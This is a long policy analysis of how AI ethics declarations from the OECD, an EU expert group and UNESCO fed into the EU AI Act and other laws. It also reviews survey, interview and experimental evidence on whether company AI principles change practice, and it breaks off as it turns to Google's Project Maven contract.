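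The OECD's clearest effect on binding law is its definition of an AI system. When European Commission officials prepared the AI Act, they chose the OECD's definition over one from their own expert group. The expert group's definition, as the European Audiovisual Observatory summarises it, described software that receives a complex goal, gathers and interprets data about its environment, and decides on the best action. In its 2021 impact assessment, which compared policy options for the law, the Commission argued that the OECD's definition would not date quickly because it did not depend on any particular technique, and that it would keep EU rules compatible with those of major trading partners.

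| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, November 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" |
| Objectives | "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" |
| How it works | Not specified | It "infers" from its input how to generate outputs | It "infers" from its input how to generate outputs |
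| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions |
| What it influences | "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| Autonomy | "varying levels of autonomy" | Varies between systems | "varying levels of autonomy" |
| Change after release | Not mentioned | Varies between systems | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |

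The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system follows the OECD's 2023 definition almost word for word. The OECD adopted its definition on 8 November 2023, a month before Parliament and the member states reached a deal on the Act, and DailyAI reported at the time that the Act was likely to include it. The EU probably influenced the OECD too. The Commission's 2021 proposal had widened the OECD's list of outputs to cover deep fakes and other content, and the OECD added "content" to its list two years later.

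This borrowing is better documented than most in the earlier cases. Before the law passed, the Commission's officials named their source and explained why they preferred it. Higgins may have taken "frugal comfort" from *Rerum Novarum*, but nobody has found a note in which he said so.

The Act would have defined AI anyway, but the wording affects which software it covers. In 2021 the Commission believed that most AI systems in use still followed human-written rules. The final Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and one of its recitals excludes software that merely executes human-written rules. (Recitals, the numbered paragraphs before a law's first article, help courts interpret the law but create no duties.) The Council of Europe's AI convention also uses the OECD's updated definition, and in 2024 California and Colorado passed laws with very similar wording.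 A definition imposes no duties by itself, which may be why so many governments could accept the same one.

### What happened to the seven requirements

In 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked them for ethics guidelines and then for policy recommendations. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) listed ten requirements. The group stressed that the guidelines were not legally binding and were no substitute for regulation. After receiving more than 500 outside submissions, it reorganised the ten requirements into seven for the final version of April 2019.

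Commission officials then did most of the work of turning the seven requirements into law. They had more than 350 organisations test a checklist version. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper (a consultation document) proposing binding requirements for high-risk AI. High-risk systems include safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices, and software that helps decide who gets a job or a welfare benefit. The impact assessment describes the resulting five requirements as "derived from the Ethics Guidelines".

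| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Where it went in the AI Act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: people must be able to oversee a high-risk system and stop it | Article |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Article |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: quality of training and test data | Article for data governance; privacy left to existing law |
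| Transparency | Articles 13 and 50: instructions for the organisations that use a system, and notice to people who deal with a chatbot | Article |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10: checks for bias in data | Partly an article; no general duty of fairness |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Recital 27, and voluntary codes of conduct | No binding requirement for high-risk systems |
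| Accountability | Articles 11, 12 and 17: documentation, logs and quality management | Article, mainly as record-keeping |

No requirement disappeared completely from the AI Act, since *Recital 27* lists all seven, though it calls them non-binding. *Recital 7* asks that the rules for high-risk systems take the guidelines into account. In 2023 the European Parliament voted for an article that would have applied six of the seven requirements to every AI system, but the article did not survive negotiations with the member states.

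The Commission said in its impact assessment that it left out privacy because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already covered it. It left out environmental and social well-being because it considered them too vague for a legal act and too difficult to put into operation. It also rejected Parliament's proposals on social responsibility and gender equality as too vague. Values that a company could test or document were therefore more likely to become duties than values that would have required it to consider whether its product was good for society.

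ALLAI's *AIA in-depth #3b* judges the 2021 proposal more harshly. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation whose founders sat on the expert group, listed human autonomy, explainability, non-discrimination, privacy and well-being among the missing requirements. Lawmakers later filled some of these gaps. The final Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI, and requires public bodies and some companies to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

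The requirements also became narrower. The guidelines addressed everyone who develops, deploys or uses AI, whereas most of the articles in the table apply only to high-risk systems. In the Commission's consultation, 42.5 per cent of respondents supported this limit and 30.6 per cent doubted it. Small businesses mostly favoured it, while more civil society organisations opposed than supported it.

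The content of the expert group's guidelines would have suited either a binding law or a voluntary label, so the guidelines did not determine that the requirements would be binding. One option in the impact assessment was a voluntary "Trustworthy AI" label for companies that met the same five requirements. Officials preferred a binding law because they doubted that a label could provide legal certainty or prevent national rules from fragmenting the European market.

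### How much did the Commission listen?

Two members of the expert group, the philosophers Thomas Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, felt that the Commission had ignored them. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, they complained that officials wrote the White Paper without any direct input from the group, published it before the group had finished its work, and left members to read about it in the press. Their main objection to its content was that it singled out particular sectors and divided AI too simply into high-risk and low-risk, and they regretted that it ignored the group's proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics. But a year later a third member, Floridi (2021), wrote in *The European Legislation on AI* that the proposed Act explicitly adopted the guidelines.

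Both accounts can be true, because officials could use the experts' finished text without consulting them again. The complaint does suggest that the experts were not the main intermediaries. Commission officials selected from the guidelines while also comparing them with the OECD's principles, Council of Europe recommendations and Parliament's demands.

The members of the expert group had not written a draft law either. Nathalie Smuha, who had coordinated the group for the Commission, responded to the proposal with members of a University of Birmingham research group. *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI* (Smuha, 2021) observed that the proposal was an attempt to give expression to "Lawful AI", which the guidelines had not addressed.

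Standards bodies are the last step between the law and a company's engineers. The Act sets general requirements and leaves the technical detail to CEN and CENELEC, two European organisations whose committees include many industry experts. A standard may determine, for example, what counts as adequate human oversight in practice. A company that follows the two organisations' official standards is legally presumed to comply. Relying on standards makes the rules easier to update, but it gives important choices to committees that few citizens have heard of.

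### Metzinger's red lines and the bans in the Act

Metzinger's better-known complaint is about the guidelines themselves. He says that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were assigned to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After several workshops their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI that conceals what it is. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that industry representatives pressed to have the term deleted throughout, and that neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" remained in the final version. Industry, counting lobby associations, held 26 of the group's 52 seats, and only four members were experts in ethics. In slides for the European Parliament, Metzinger (2019) wrote that the guidelines had "no real normative substance"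 in their concrete recommendations.

This account comes mainly from people who lost the argument. Ursula Pachl, of the European consumer organisation BEUC, supported the account and named the head of the technology lobby Digitaleurope as a leading opponent of red lines. The lobbyist declined to comment. The group also removed a section on long-term risks such as artificial consciousness, though this was not industry's doing. Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum had threatened to resign over the section, and Floridi confirms that he insisted on removing it because he considered it unscientific speculation.

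Metzinger nevertheless called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject. In extracts published in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he described them as "a compromise of which I am not proud" and argued that, realistically, only the next European Commission could draw proper red lines.

His own group partly reversed itself within three months. ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* lists a ban on mass scoring of individuals with AI among the recommendations in the group's second report. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, thought the report put too much emphasis on spreading AI quickly, but it welcomed this ban and the call for criteria for further red lines. When the Commission proposed to ban social scoring in 2021, it cited the report, an open letter from more than 60 non-governmental organisations and a request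 from Parliament.

The final Act treats each of Metzinger's four examples differently. It bans companies and public authorities from social scoring that leads to people being treated badly without justification or in settings unrelated to the one the data came from. It bans the police from using live facial recognition to identify people in public, except for purposes such as finding missing persons and suspects in serious crimes. AI that could pass for a person remains legal, but companies must generally tell people that they are dealing with a machine. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons, because the Commission considered military AI a matter for the EU's foreign and security policy.

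The Act also bans practices that are not on Metzinger's reported list. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that the Commission's proposal did not ban certain systems that recognise emotions, sort people by biometric data, build facial recognition databases or predict individuals' crimes. Lawmakers added restrictions on all of them after campaigns by AlgorithmWatch, Access Now and other organisations. In 2021, the Commission had rejected the campaigners' request to ban predictive policing because it thought transparency and human oversight would be enough. These prohibitions therefore owe much more to Parliament and campaigners than to the Ethics Guidelines. They have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator.

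Metzinger also accused companies of using ethics debates to delay or prevent legislation, as Times Higher Education reported in April 2019. Any such plan for the EU's guidelines mostly failed. Work on the guidelines interrupted the expert group's discussion of possible laws in November 2018, according to Klöver and Fanta, but the group delivered its policy recommendations in June 2019. The next month Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the Commission, promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days. She missed that deadline, though the Commission published the White Paper within the 100 days. Industry influence kept Metzinger's red lines out of the non-binding guidelines, but campaigners later got several of them into the law.

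### UNESCO's Recommendation and its readiness assessments

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The United States was not a member at the time. The text is broader than the OECD's, with chapters on culture, gender and the environment. It also rejects the use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, the kind of red line that the EU's expert group removed. China joined the consensus, which suggests that some governments did not expect the text to constrain them much.

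UNESCO tries to put the Recommendation into practice through readiness assessments. A government agrees to take part, and local researchers answer a long questionnaire about the country's laws, society, economy, research and education, and technical infrastructure. They consult officials, companies and civil society, then publish a report that recommends reforms. UNESCO cannot make the government carry out the reforms. By 2024 it was working on assessments with more than 50 countries, some of which had only begun.

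Chile is the most promising example of an assessment that led to a bill. It was among the first countries to complete one, in 2023. In May 2024 its government published an updated national AI policy and sent Congress an AI bill, and UNESCO presented both as following its recommendations. The timing fits, and the government had presumably read the assessment. But the bill sorts AI systems by level of risk and bans the most dangerous, which is the structure of the EU's Act rather than of UNESCO's Recommendation. The assessment may have helped put legislation on the government's agenda, but much of the bill's design came from the EU.

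Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024. The country's assessment with UNESCO could not have shaped the draft behind the bill, because a commission of jurists delivered that draft in December 2022, before UNESCO published its assessment method. UNESCO's Recommendation, the OECD's principles and the EU's proposal were already available to the jurists.

UNESCO's influence is hard to isolate because there are so many similar texts. In her bachelor's thesis, *Charting Corporate Compass*, Segura Correa (2024) cites a Council of Europe count of 214 AI frameworks from international organisations between 2015 and 2023. She compares the Recommendation with four Google and Microsoft documents and argues that it affected how companies approached matters such as safety and human rights. But both companies had published AI principles by 2018, three years before the Recommendation, and shared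 themes cannot show who influenced whom.

UNESCO's Recommendation had even less opportunity to influence the EU's proposal, which the Commission published seven months before the Recommendation was adopted. The Commission's impact assessment refers several times to a draft of the Recommendation, though it attributes the draft to UNICEF, the UN children's agency. It notes the draft's support for people's right to know when they are dealing with a machine. Officials used the draft to show that other bodies agreed with them, and did not claim to have derived any requirement from it.

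### Product safety, data protection and ChatGPT

A sceptic could argue that the EU would have passed much the same Act without any of these declarations, and the demand for legislation does predate them. Parliament asked for civil-law rules on robotics in February 2017, and that October the heads of government called for a "sense of urgency" about trends including AI, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021). In the same sentence they asked for high ethical standards, so the Ethics Guidelines look like an early product of the political pressure that later led to the Act.

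Many of the AI Act's procedures come from product safety law. Since the 1980s the EU has set essential requirements for products such as toys and lifts, let standards bodies fill in the detail, and required manufacturers to show that their goods comply before selling them. National inspectors then check goods on the market. The Act applies this system to software. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh considered checks before sale the best proposal in the White Paper, because they would encourage companies to consider ethics while designing a product. But the Commission had already used such checks for decades, so it did not need ethicists to suggest them.

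The AI Act also drew on data protection law. Floridi writes that it inherited the GDPR's approach of protecting human dignity and fundamental rights. Like the GDPR, it applies to foreign companies and ties its largest fines to worldwide turnover. The two laws still overlap. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that an AI system may fall outside the Act's prohibitions and still be unlawful under the GDPR.

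These older laws explain more about how the Act works than about what it requires. The rules for lifts included no checks for training data and no duty to let a person override an automated recommendation. The impact assessment names the guidelines as the source of the whole list of requirements, and the Commission had already tested a version of that list with hundreds of organisations. Without the guidelines, officials might still have arrived at human oversight, because the GDPR already gave people some right to human intervention in automated decisions, and they would probably have required accuracy and documentation too. But having the list ready probably saved time when von der Leyen wanted legislation quickly.

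OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 19 months after the Commission had proposed the Act, so it cannot have caused the rules for high-risk systems or the original bans, but it did change the negotiations. The 2021 proposal regulated AI by its intended use, which made little sense for a model that can write poems, computer code and job references. Parliament's negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, whose names head the European Parliament's *Draft Compromise Amendments on the Draft Report* (2023), pressed for rules on such models. The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI, supplemented by a voluntary code of practice, although none of the 2019 declarations had called for such a chapter.

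A comparison of countries suggests that whether a government legislated on AI depended much more on its politics and habits of regulation than on the principles it had endorsed. The United States and the United Kingdom adhere to the same OECD principles as the EU's largest members, but neither has passed a general AI law comparable to the EU's. China does not adhere to them, yet it introduced binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on generative AI in 2023.

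The EU would therefore very probably have had an AI law in the 2020s without the OECD, the expert group or UNESCO. The law would have defined AI differently, and its list of requirements for high-risk systems would probably have been somewhat different. UNESCO appears to have contributed almost nothing to the EU's law, though it may have mattered more in countries with less regulatory experience, such as those that asked for an assessment.

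### The Digital Omnibus of 2026

The requirements that came from the Ethics Guidelines were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act first. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

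One reason for the delay was that the standards were not ready. CEN and CENELEC had missed their original deadline of April 2025, and companies complained that they could not prepare for rules whose technical meaning was unsettled. Businesses and several governments had also been asking for lighter regulation. Seven years after the expert group finished its guidelines, no company faces a penalty for breaching the articles on human oversight, data governance or robustness. Some may have started to comply early, but the Act's effect on their conduct is still mostly predicted rather than observed.

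The same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, followed public anger early that year over sexualised images of real people that users had made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Respect for human dignity had been in the Ethics Guidelines since 2019, but it took a scandal with identifiable victims to produce this rule. The EU brought it into force within months, while postponing the duties that officials had derived from the guidelines.

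## Company AI principles: what surveys, interviews and experiments find

Most countries have no general AI law, and the EU has postponed the main duties in its own, so for now companies largely decide for themselves how seriously to take the principles they publish. Researchers have surveyed companies, interviewed their staff and, very occasionally, run experiments to find out whether the principles change anything. Many companies now have specialist staff, tests and paperwork that hardly existed in 2019, but there is much less evidence that the principles produced these changes. Employees who want their company to do more tend to appeal to the law or product quality.

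### Who publishes principles

Few companies publish AI principles. *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices* (Ahmed and Jia, 2024) found 125 such documents from 2018 to 2022 among more than 8,700 firms. The documents were very similar, as were those in the wider surveys of AI declarations.

Ahmed and Jia think companies adopt principles partly to recruit. AI scientists are scarce and many care about the social effects of their work, so companies must offer them more than money. Ahmed and Jia matched the documents with American job advertisements, patents and research papers. A one-unit increase in their measure of vacancies for AI researchers went with 22 per cent higher odds of having principles. Most of this relationship came from deep learning, where scientists were hardest to find. The odds were also higher at firms whose scientists worked more with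 universities, where most research on responsible AI takes place.

Another possible explanation is that companies working on AI adopt principles because they notice its dangers sooner than others do. Ahmed and Jia tested this by comparing research papers with patents. Firms that published AI research were more likely to have principles, but firms that patented AI inventions were not, although they presumably see the same dangers. The comparison is useful but does not rule out publicity as a cause, because a company known for its research may also attract more criticism.

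Even if companies adopt AI principles partly to attract recruits, the principles could still be sincere. Employees who are hard to replace can also cause problems for an employer that ignores their views, as Google's employees did over a military contract in 2018.

### What start-ups gave up

A company that gives up money because of its principles provides better evidence that they change behaviour than one that only publishes them. Bessen, Impink and Seamans surveyed AI start-ups in early 2021 for *Ethical AI Development* (2022). Of the 160 firms they analysed, 93 had AI principles. Of those 93, 37 (about 40 per cent) said they had turned down business because of their principles, 33 (about 35 per cent) had stopped using some training data and 10 (about 11 per cent) had dismissed an employee. More than half reported at least one of these actions.

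Turning away a customer is a serious step for a young company, and almost half of the firms that answered had fewer than eleven employees. But founders and other executives were describing their own conduct. Only 6 per cent of the start-ups contacted replied, and those proud of their ethics may have been more willing to do so. The researchers put these questions only to firms with principles, so the survey does not show how many firms without them had also refused a customer or dropped data. Bessen and colleagues acknowledge that firms might have made some of these decisions anyway.

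Start-ups that shared data with a large technology company were 23 percentage points more likely than others to have AI principles, and those that had dealt with the GDPR were 24 points more likely. In the GDPR group, a binding law may have encouraged voluntary principles, rather than the other way round. Firms with GDPR experience were also more likely to have dropped training data. But the researchers counted a firm as experienced if it had deleted data to comply with the GDPR, so some firms may have reported the same deletion twice, once as compliance and once as ethics.

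### What 161 studies of practitioners found

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence about what happens inside companies. It reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who build AI products or work on their governance. Five of the nine reviewers work for Microsoft Research, so they know the industry well, but Microsoft is also one of the companies in question.

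Practitioners have become much more aware of ethical problems. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or transparency as relevant to their own work, and some believed that their work raised no such issues. More recent interviewees usually recognised these concerns, even if they had no formal responsibility for them. Comparisons between different groups of interviewees are weak evidence of change, but Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, when they said that people around them took AI ethics more seriously than before.

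Daily work has also changed. Fairness testing checks whether a system treats groups of people differently, for example by rejecting more qualified women than men. In the early studies, developers often found such problems by accident or after a public complaint. One study reported instructions to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for biases. Since 2023, researchers have found more teams that test routinely and start before building the model. Companies have created jobs for AI ethics specialists, and some count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

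In the same literature, more than 120 of the 161 papers reported that practitioners lacked training, including those whose job was responsible AI. More than 120 also described a lack of support from employers, usually because new products took priority. Poor training can make a test worthless. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify the model. In another, people tried to prevent bias against women by deleting the data on sex, which often fails because a model can infer sex from other data.

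#### Where awareness comes from

Deng and colleagues found that law and company policy both shape which issues practitioners know about, though the importance of each varies by region. Europeans often said they had learned about these issues through the GDPR. Americans and Britons more often mentioned public debate or their employer's policies, and several had realised the subject mattered when their company introduced rules on it. Australian practitioners cited their government's voluntary AI Ethics Principles, which is unusually direct evidence that a declaration reached the people who build AI.

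Awareness in this sense is only a first step. Deng and colleagues distinguish it from knowing how to fix a problem and from valuing the solution more than a quick release. A developer can know the company's fairness policy and still lack both the skill and the time to test for fairness.

They also found that some companies wrote internal policies, hired staff and set up reviews because they expected regulation that was not yet in force. This makes it harder to credit company principles for changes since 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act. A firm that published principles and then hired an ethics team may have done both to prepare for the law.

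#### Two controlled experiments

Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and only two were controlled experiments. In such an experiment, researchers might randomly assign some teams to a new policy and compare them with teams that carry on as before.

Interviews are good for finding out how a policy works or why staff ignore it, but an engineer at a company with principles cannot know how she would have behaved without them. Most of the evidence on company principles is testimony, and there are almost no studies making the comparisons that would best show cause and effect. The testimony also comes mostly from a few countries. About 80 per cent of the papers included participants from the United States, while only nine included anyone from Asia. Deng and colleagues call for more research on the laboratories that build the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and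 Google DeepMind.

### Launches, targets and reorganisations

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), a smaller study, explains why a company with sincere ethics staff may still change little. The researchers interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked on responsible AI, mostly at technology companies. They approached more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice.

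Ethics staff generally found their colleagues friendly but had little authority. Product managers controlled the time and money, and senior managers wanted frequent launches. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model, when any serious change would delay its release. One former employee said that sometimes no vice-president would support her team if it got in the way of a launch.

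Performance targets made this worse. Companies judged teams by revenue or the number of users, and ethics staff struggled to turn fairness into a comparable figure. Engineers would ask whether the threshold was 80 or 85 per cent, which law and research often did not clearly answer. An intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged had to look for proof that restraint would cost less than the harm it prevented, but he never saw any that strong.

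Frequent reorganisations also disrupted the work, and the same intern had three bosses in three months. Staff who cannot order a change have to persuade people, and they lose much of their influence when a company moves those people to other teams.

Ali and colleagues use "decoupling" to mean a gap between a company's formal policy and its daily practice, or between its practice and the results. One director they spoke to, who worked outside the ethics field, had never consulted his company's fairness team. He told them that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was "well-managed", though academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

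Frustrated employees may have been more willing to talk, and 25 interviews cannot show how common these problems are. But most of the papers that Deng and colleagues later reviewed also describe weak support from employers. Stanford HAI's *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a policy brief based on the interviews, argues that regulation could give executives a reason to prioritise ethics and could protect employees who raise concerns.

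### What companies disclose

The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers many more companies in less depth. It draws mainly on the public documents of 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. A language model extracted only explicitly stated information from annual reports, policies and web pages. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

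| What the company disclosed | Share of 2,972 companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| Any assessment of AI's impact | 28% |
| A way to trace an AI system's ethical effects to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% |
| Use of an AI governance framework | 13% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
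| An AI ethics committee | 3.8% |
| A formal register of AI models | 2.7% |

Companies were much more likely to disclose an AI strategy than the means of carrying it out. Two fifths reported that a board or committee oversaw AI, but fewer than 3 per cent reported a register of their AI models. Without a register, a board may not know which models it is overseeing. Even among the 836 companies that had assessed AI's impact in some way, only 28.7 per cent reported a policy on human oversight. Sixty per cent of companies worth $50 billion or more had an AI strategy, compared with 33 per cent of those worth less than $2 billion.

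These figures measure what companies disclose, which may be less than what they do. A bank might keep a register of its models and not mention it publicly, but it would probably want investors to know about a board committee. The gap between policy and practice may therefore be smaller than the table suggests. The publishers also have an interest in the result, because they are encouraging companies and investors to join the initiative that produced the data.

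Some companies disclose AI strategies that include no ethical principles. Thomson Reuters reports that in an earlier sample of 1,000 companies, 48 per cent disclosed AI strategies or guidelines and 71 per cent of those companies included principles, so only about a third of the sample had stated any.

The companies that named a framework cited a law more often than declarations. Of the 13 per cent that followed one, 53 per cent cited the EU's AI Act, and nearly half of those operated outside the EU. Some of these must obey the Act because they sell in the EU, and others may want one set of rules for every market. Another 12 per cent cited voluntary guidance from NIST, the American standards institute, and 10 per cent cited international technical standards. Fewer cited the OECD's principles or UNESCO's Recommendation, although the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO had based their questionnaire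 on the Recommendation.

### Does reading a code change decisions?

The best-known experiment on the subject tested a professional code rather than a company's AI principles. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, intends its code of ethics to be a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it works that way with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States.

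The participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the rest only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then read short descriptions of 11 dilemmas, most of them adapted from questions that programmers had posted online, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

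The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any of the 11 dilemmas. One dilemma concerned an employee who could copy confidential software code to a personal hard drive to work at home. Among the professionals, 5 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics said they would make the copy, as did 6 of the 56 who had not. The result was the same when the researchers counted only the students who had opened the code of ethics or spent at least 30 seconds on the background page.

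The experiment is good evidence that showing developers a code just before a decision does not have a large effect, but it could have missed a moderate one. On a dilemma about reporting a problem, 18 per cent of the professionals who had seen the code chose one of the two options, compared with 34 per cent of the others. With groups this small, even that difference could be due to chance. The comparison group had also heard that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured only what the ACM's text added to that assurance.

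The participants had no manager, deadline or bonus to consider, and nobody would have checked whether they followed the code. The experiment did not test other ways a company's principles might work, such as through a review that can stop a launch. Ali and colleagues found those other ways weak in practice.

Several earlier experiments in other fields found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code. Others found no effect, including the study of business students that McNamara and colleagues adapted. A direct replication with developers would help, but experiments in this field are rare. *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019) cites the 2018 experiment but evaluated a method for making ethical decisions in software projects rather than testing a code again.

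News stories may influence developers more than codes do. One of the dilemmas resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers programmed diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. None of the 19 students who recognised the story said they would write such software, but some of the others said they would. The study did not randomly assign who knew about Volkswagen, so the students who followed the news may have been more cautious to begin with.

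### Ethics washing and the case for internal advocates

The gap between policy and practice is the main evidence for the charge of ethics washing. Some firms have treated ethics work as dispensable, and Ahmed and Jia note that many firms reduced their AI ethics teams during layoffs.

The charge does not fit every company. De Laat concluded that it did not apply to the three or so large companies that had done most to implement their principles, partly because they had developed tools for responsible AI and released them for others to use. The start-ups that gave up customers or data also did more than advertise. About ten of the 24 companies de Laat studied had publicly called for government regulation of AI, mostly for high-risk uses only. These calls are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies published principles to keep regulation away, though a company may ask for limited regulation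 to avoid something stricter.

Defenders of AI principles also argue that employees can quote them back to executives, even if the executives published them for the wrong reasons. McNamara and colleagues cite earlier research which found that one benefit of a code of ethics is that it gives staff a reason to refuse an unethical task. Ali and colleagues do not see principles as simply ethics washing, because individual advocates sometimes got products changed.

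But the advocates in their study seldom seem to have won by quoting principles. One of them, whom the researchers call Kate, said she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Deng and colleagues list four ways practitioners hope to win more support, none of which is citing the company's own principles: making the work easier, pointing to long-term profit and reputation, showing that customers want it, and citing current or future regulation.

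Speaking up can also be risky. One interviewee left a company where he had started the ethics work, because he expected to become a whistle-blower with no protection. According to Altiorem's *Responsible AI in practice*, a summary of the study of 2,972 companies, only 2.3 per cent showed evidence of an internal complaints procedure for AI. Employees who want to invoke the principles may therefore have no formal channel for doing so.

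AI principles may help advocates more by getting them hired than by helping them win arguments. An executive who has publicly promised fair AI needs someone to work on it, and that person may then achieve something without appealing to the principles. This is plausible, but showing that the principles created the job would require a comparison with similar companies that made no such promise.

Binding law does not automatically solve the problem either. Deng and colleagues cite Edelman's research on how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law. Employers set up formal procedures, which courts could treat as evidence of good conduct even when their practices had not changed. Companies could respond to AI laws in the same way, by creating committees and documents that have little effect on their products.

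### Principles as training material

Since 2022, AI developers have also used written principles to train models. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A language model answers a harmful request, then criticises and rewrites its answer using a principle from a written list, the "constitution". The developers train the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. The developers use those choices to train a scoring system, which guides further training.

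In 2023 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that drew on sources as different as the United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The UN declaration thus became training material for a commercial product. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution that explains the reasons behind its guidance.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. It requires a model to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than bypass the rules.

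Using principles this way removes some of the obstacles that ethics staff face, since nobody has to persuade a product team to apply a principle to each answer. The company still chooses the principles and decides how much weight to give them in training. Researchers can also train similar models with and without a constitution and compare them, which is hard to do with companies. When Bai and colleagues did so, human raters judged the models trained with the constitution less harmful than models trained on human feedback alone. This is stronger evidence that written principles changed behaviour than any of the company studies provide, although it concerns the behaviour of models rather than companies.

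Later tests found that models follow such documents imperfectly. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against the developers' published rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models situations in which two reasonable principles conflicted. The models' responses differed significantly in more than 70,000 cases, and strong disagreement often indicated that the written rules were contradictory or unclear. Human readers also find declarations unclear when they use "fairness" to mean different things. Nobody can yet test whether Microsoft's code works better, because the company had not used the September draft in training and plans to use a revised version from 2027.

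## Company limits on military AI: Google and Anthropic

Military contracts are a hard test of a company's principles because the customer is rich and powerful and can retaliate. Google gave up a Pentagon contract in 2018 and pledged not to build AI for weapons, but it withdrew the pledge in 2025 and signed a much broader military deal in 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop two limits from its terms for the Pentagon. The Pentagon then excluded the company as a supply-chain risk, and the two sides are still in court.

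### Project Maven and the staff petition

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reports that Google signed its contract in September 2017 as part of an effort by Diane Greene, head of its cloud business, to win government customers. Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the contract in March 2018.

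In April about 4,000 employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and about a dozen later resigned (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). One of them told Gizmodo (2018) that they had become less and less impressed with how the company treated people's concerns. In the letter, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, the signatories demanded that Google cancel Maven and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". They also warned that the contract would make it harder for Google to compete for talent, which executives had reason to take seriously because AI researchers were scarce.

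On 1 June, Greene told her staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. The Intercept (2018) reported that the company did not promise to turn down other military AI contracts.

### What the 2018 principles changed

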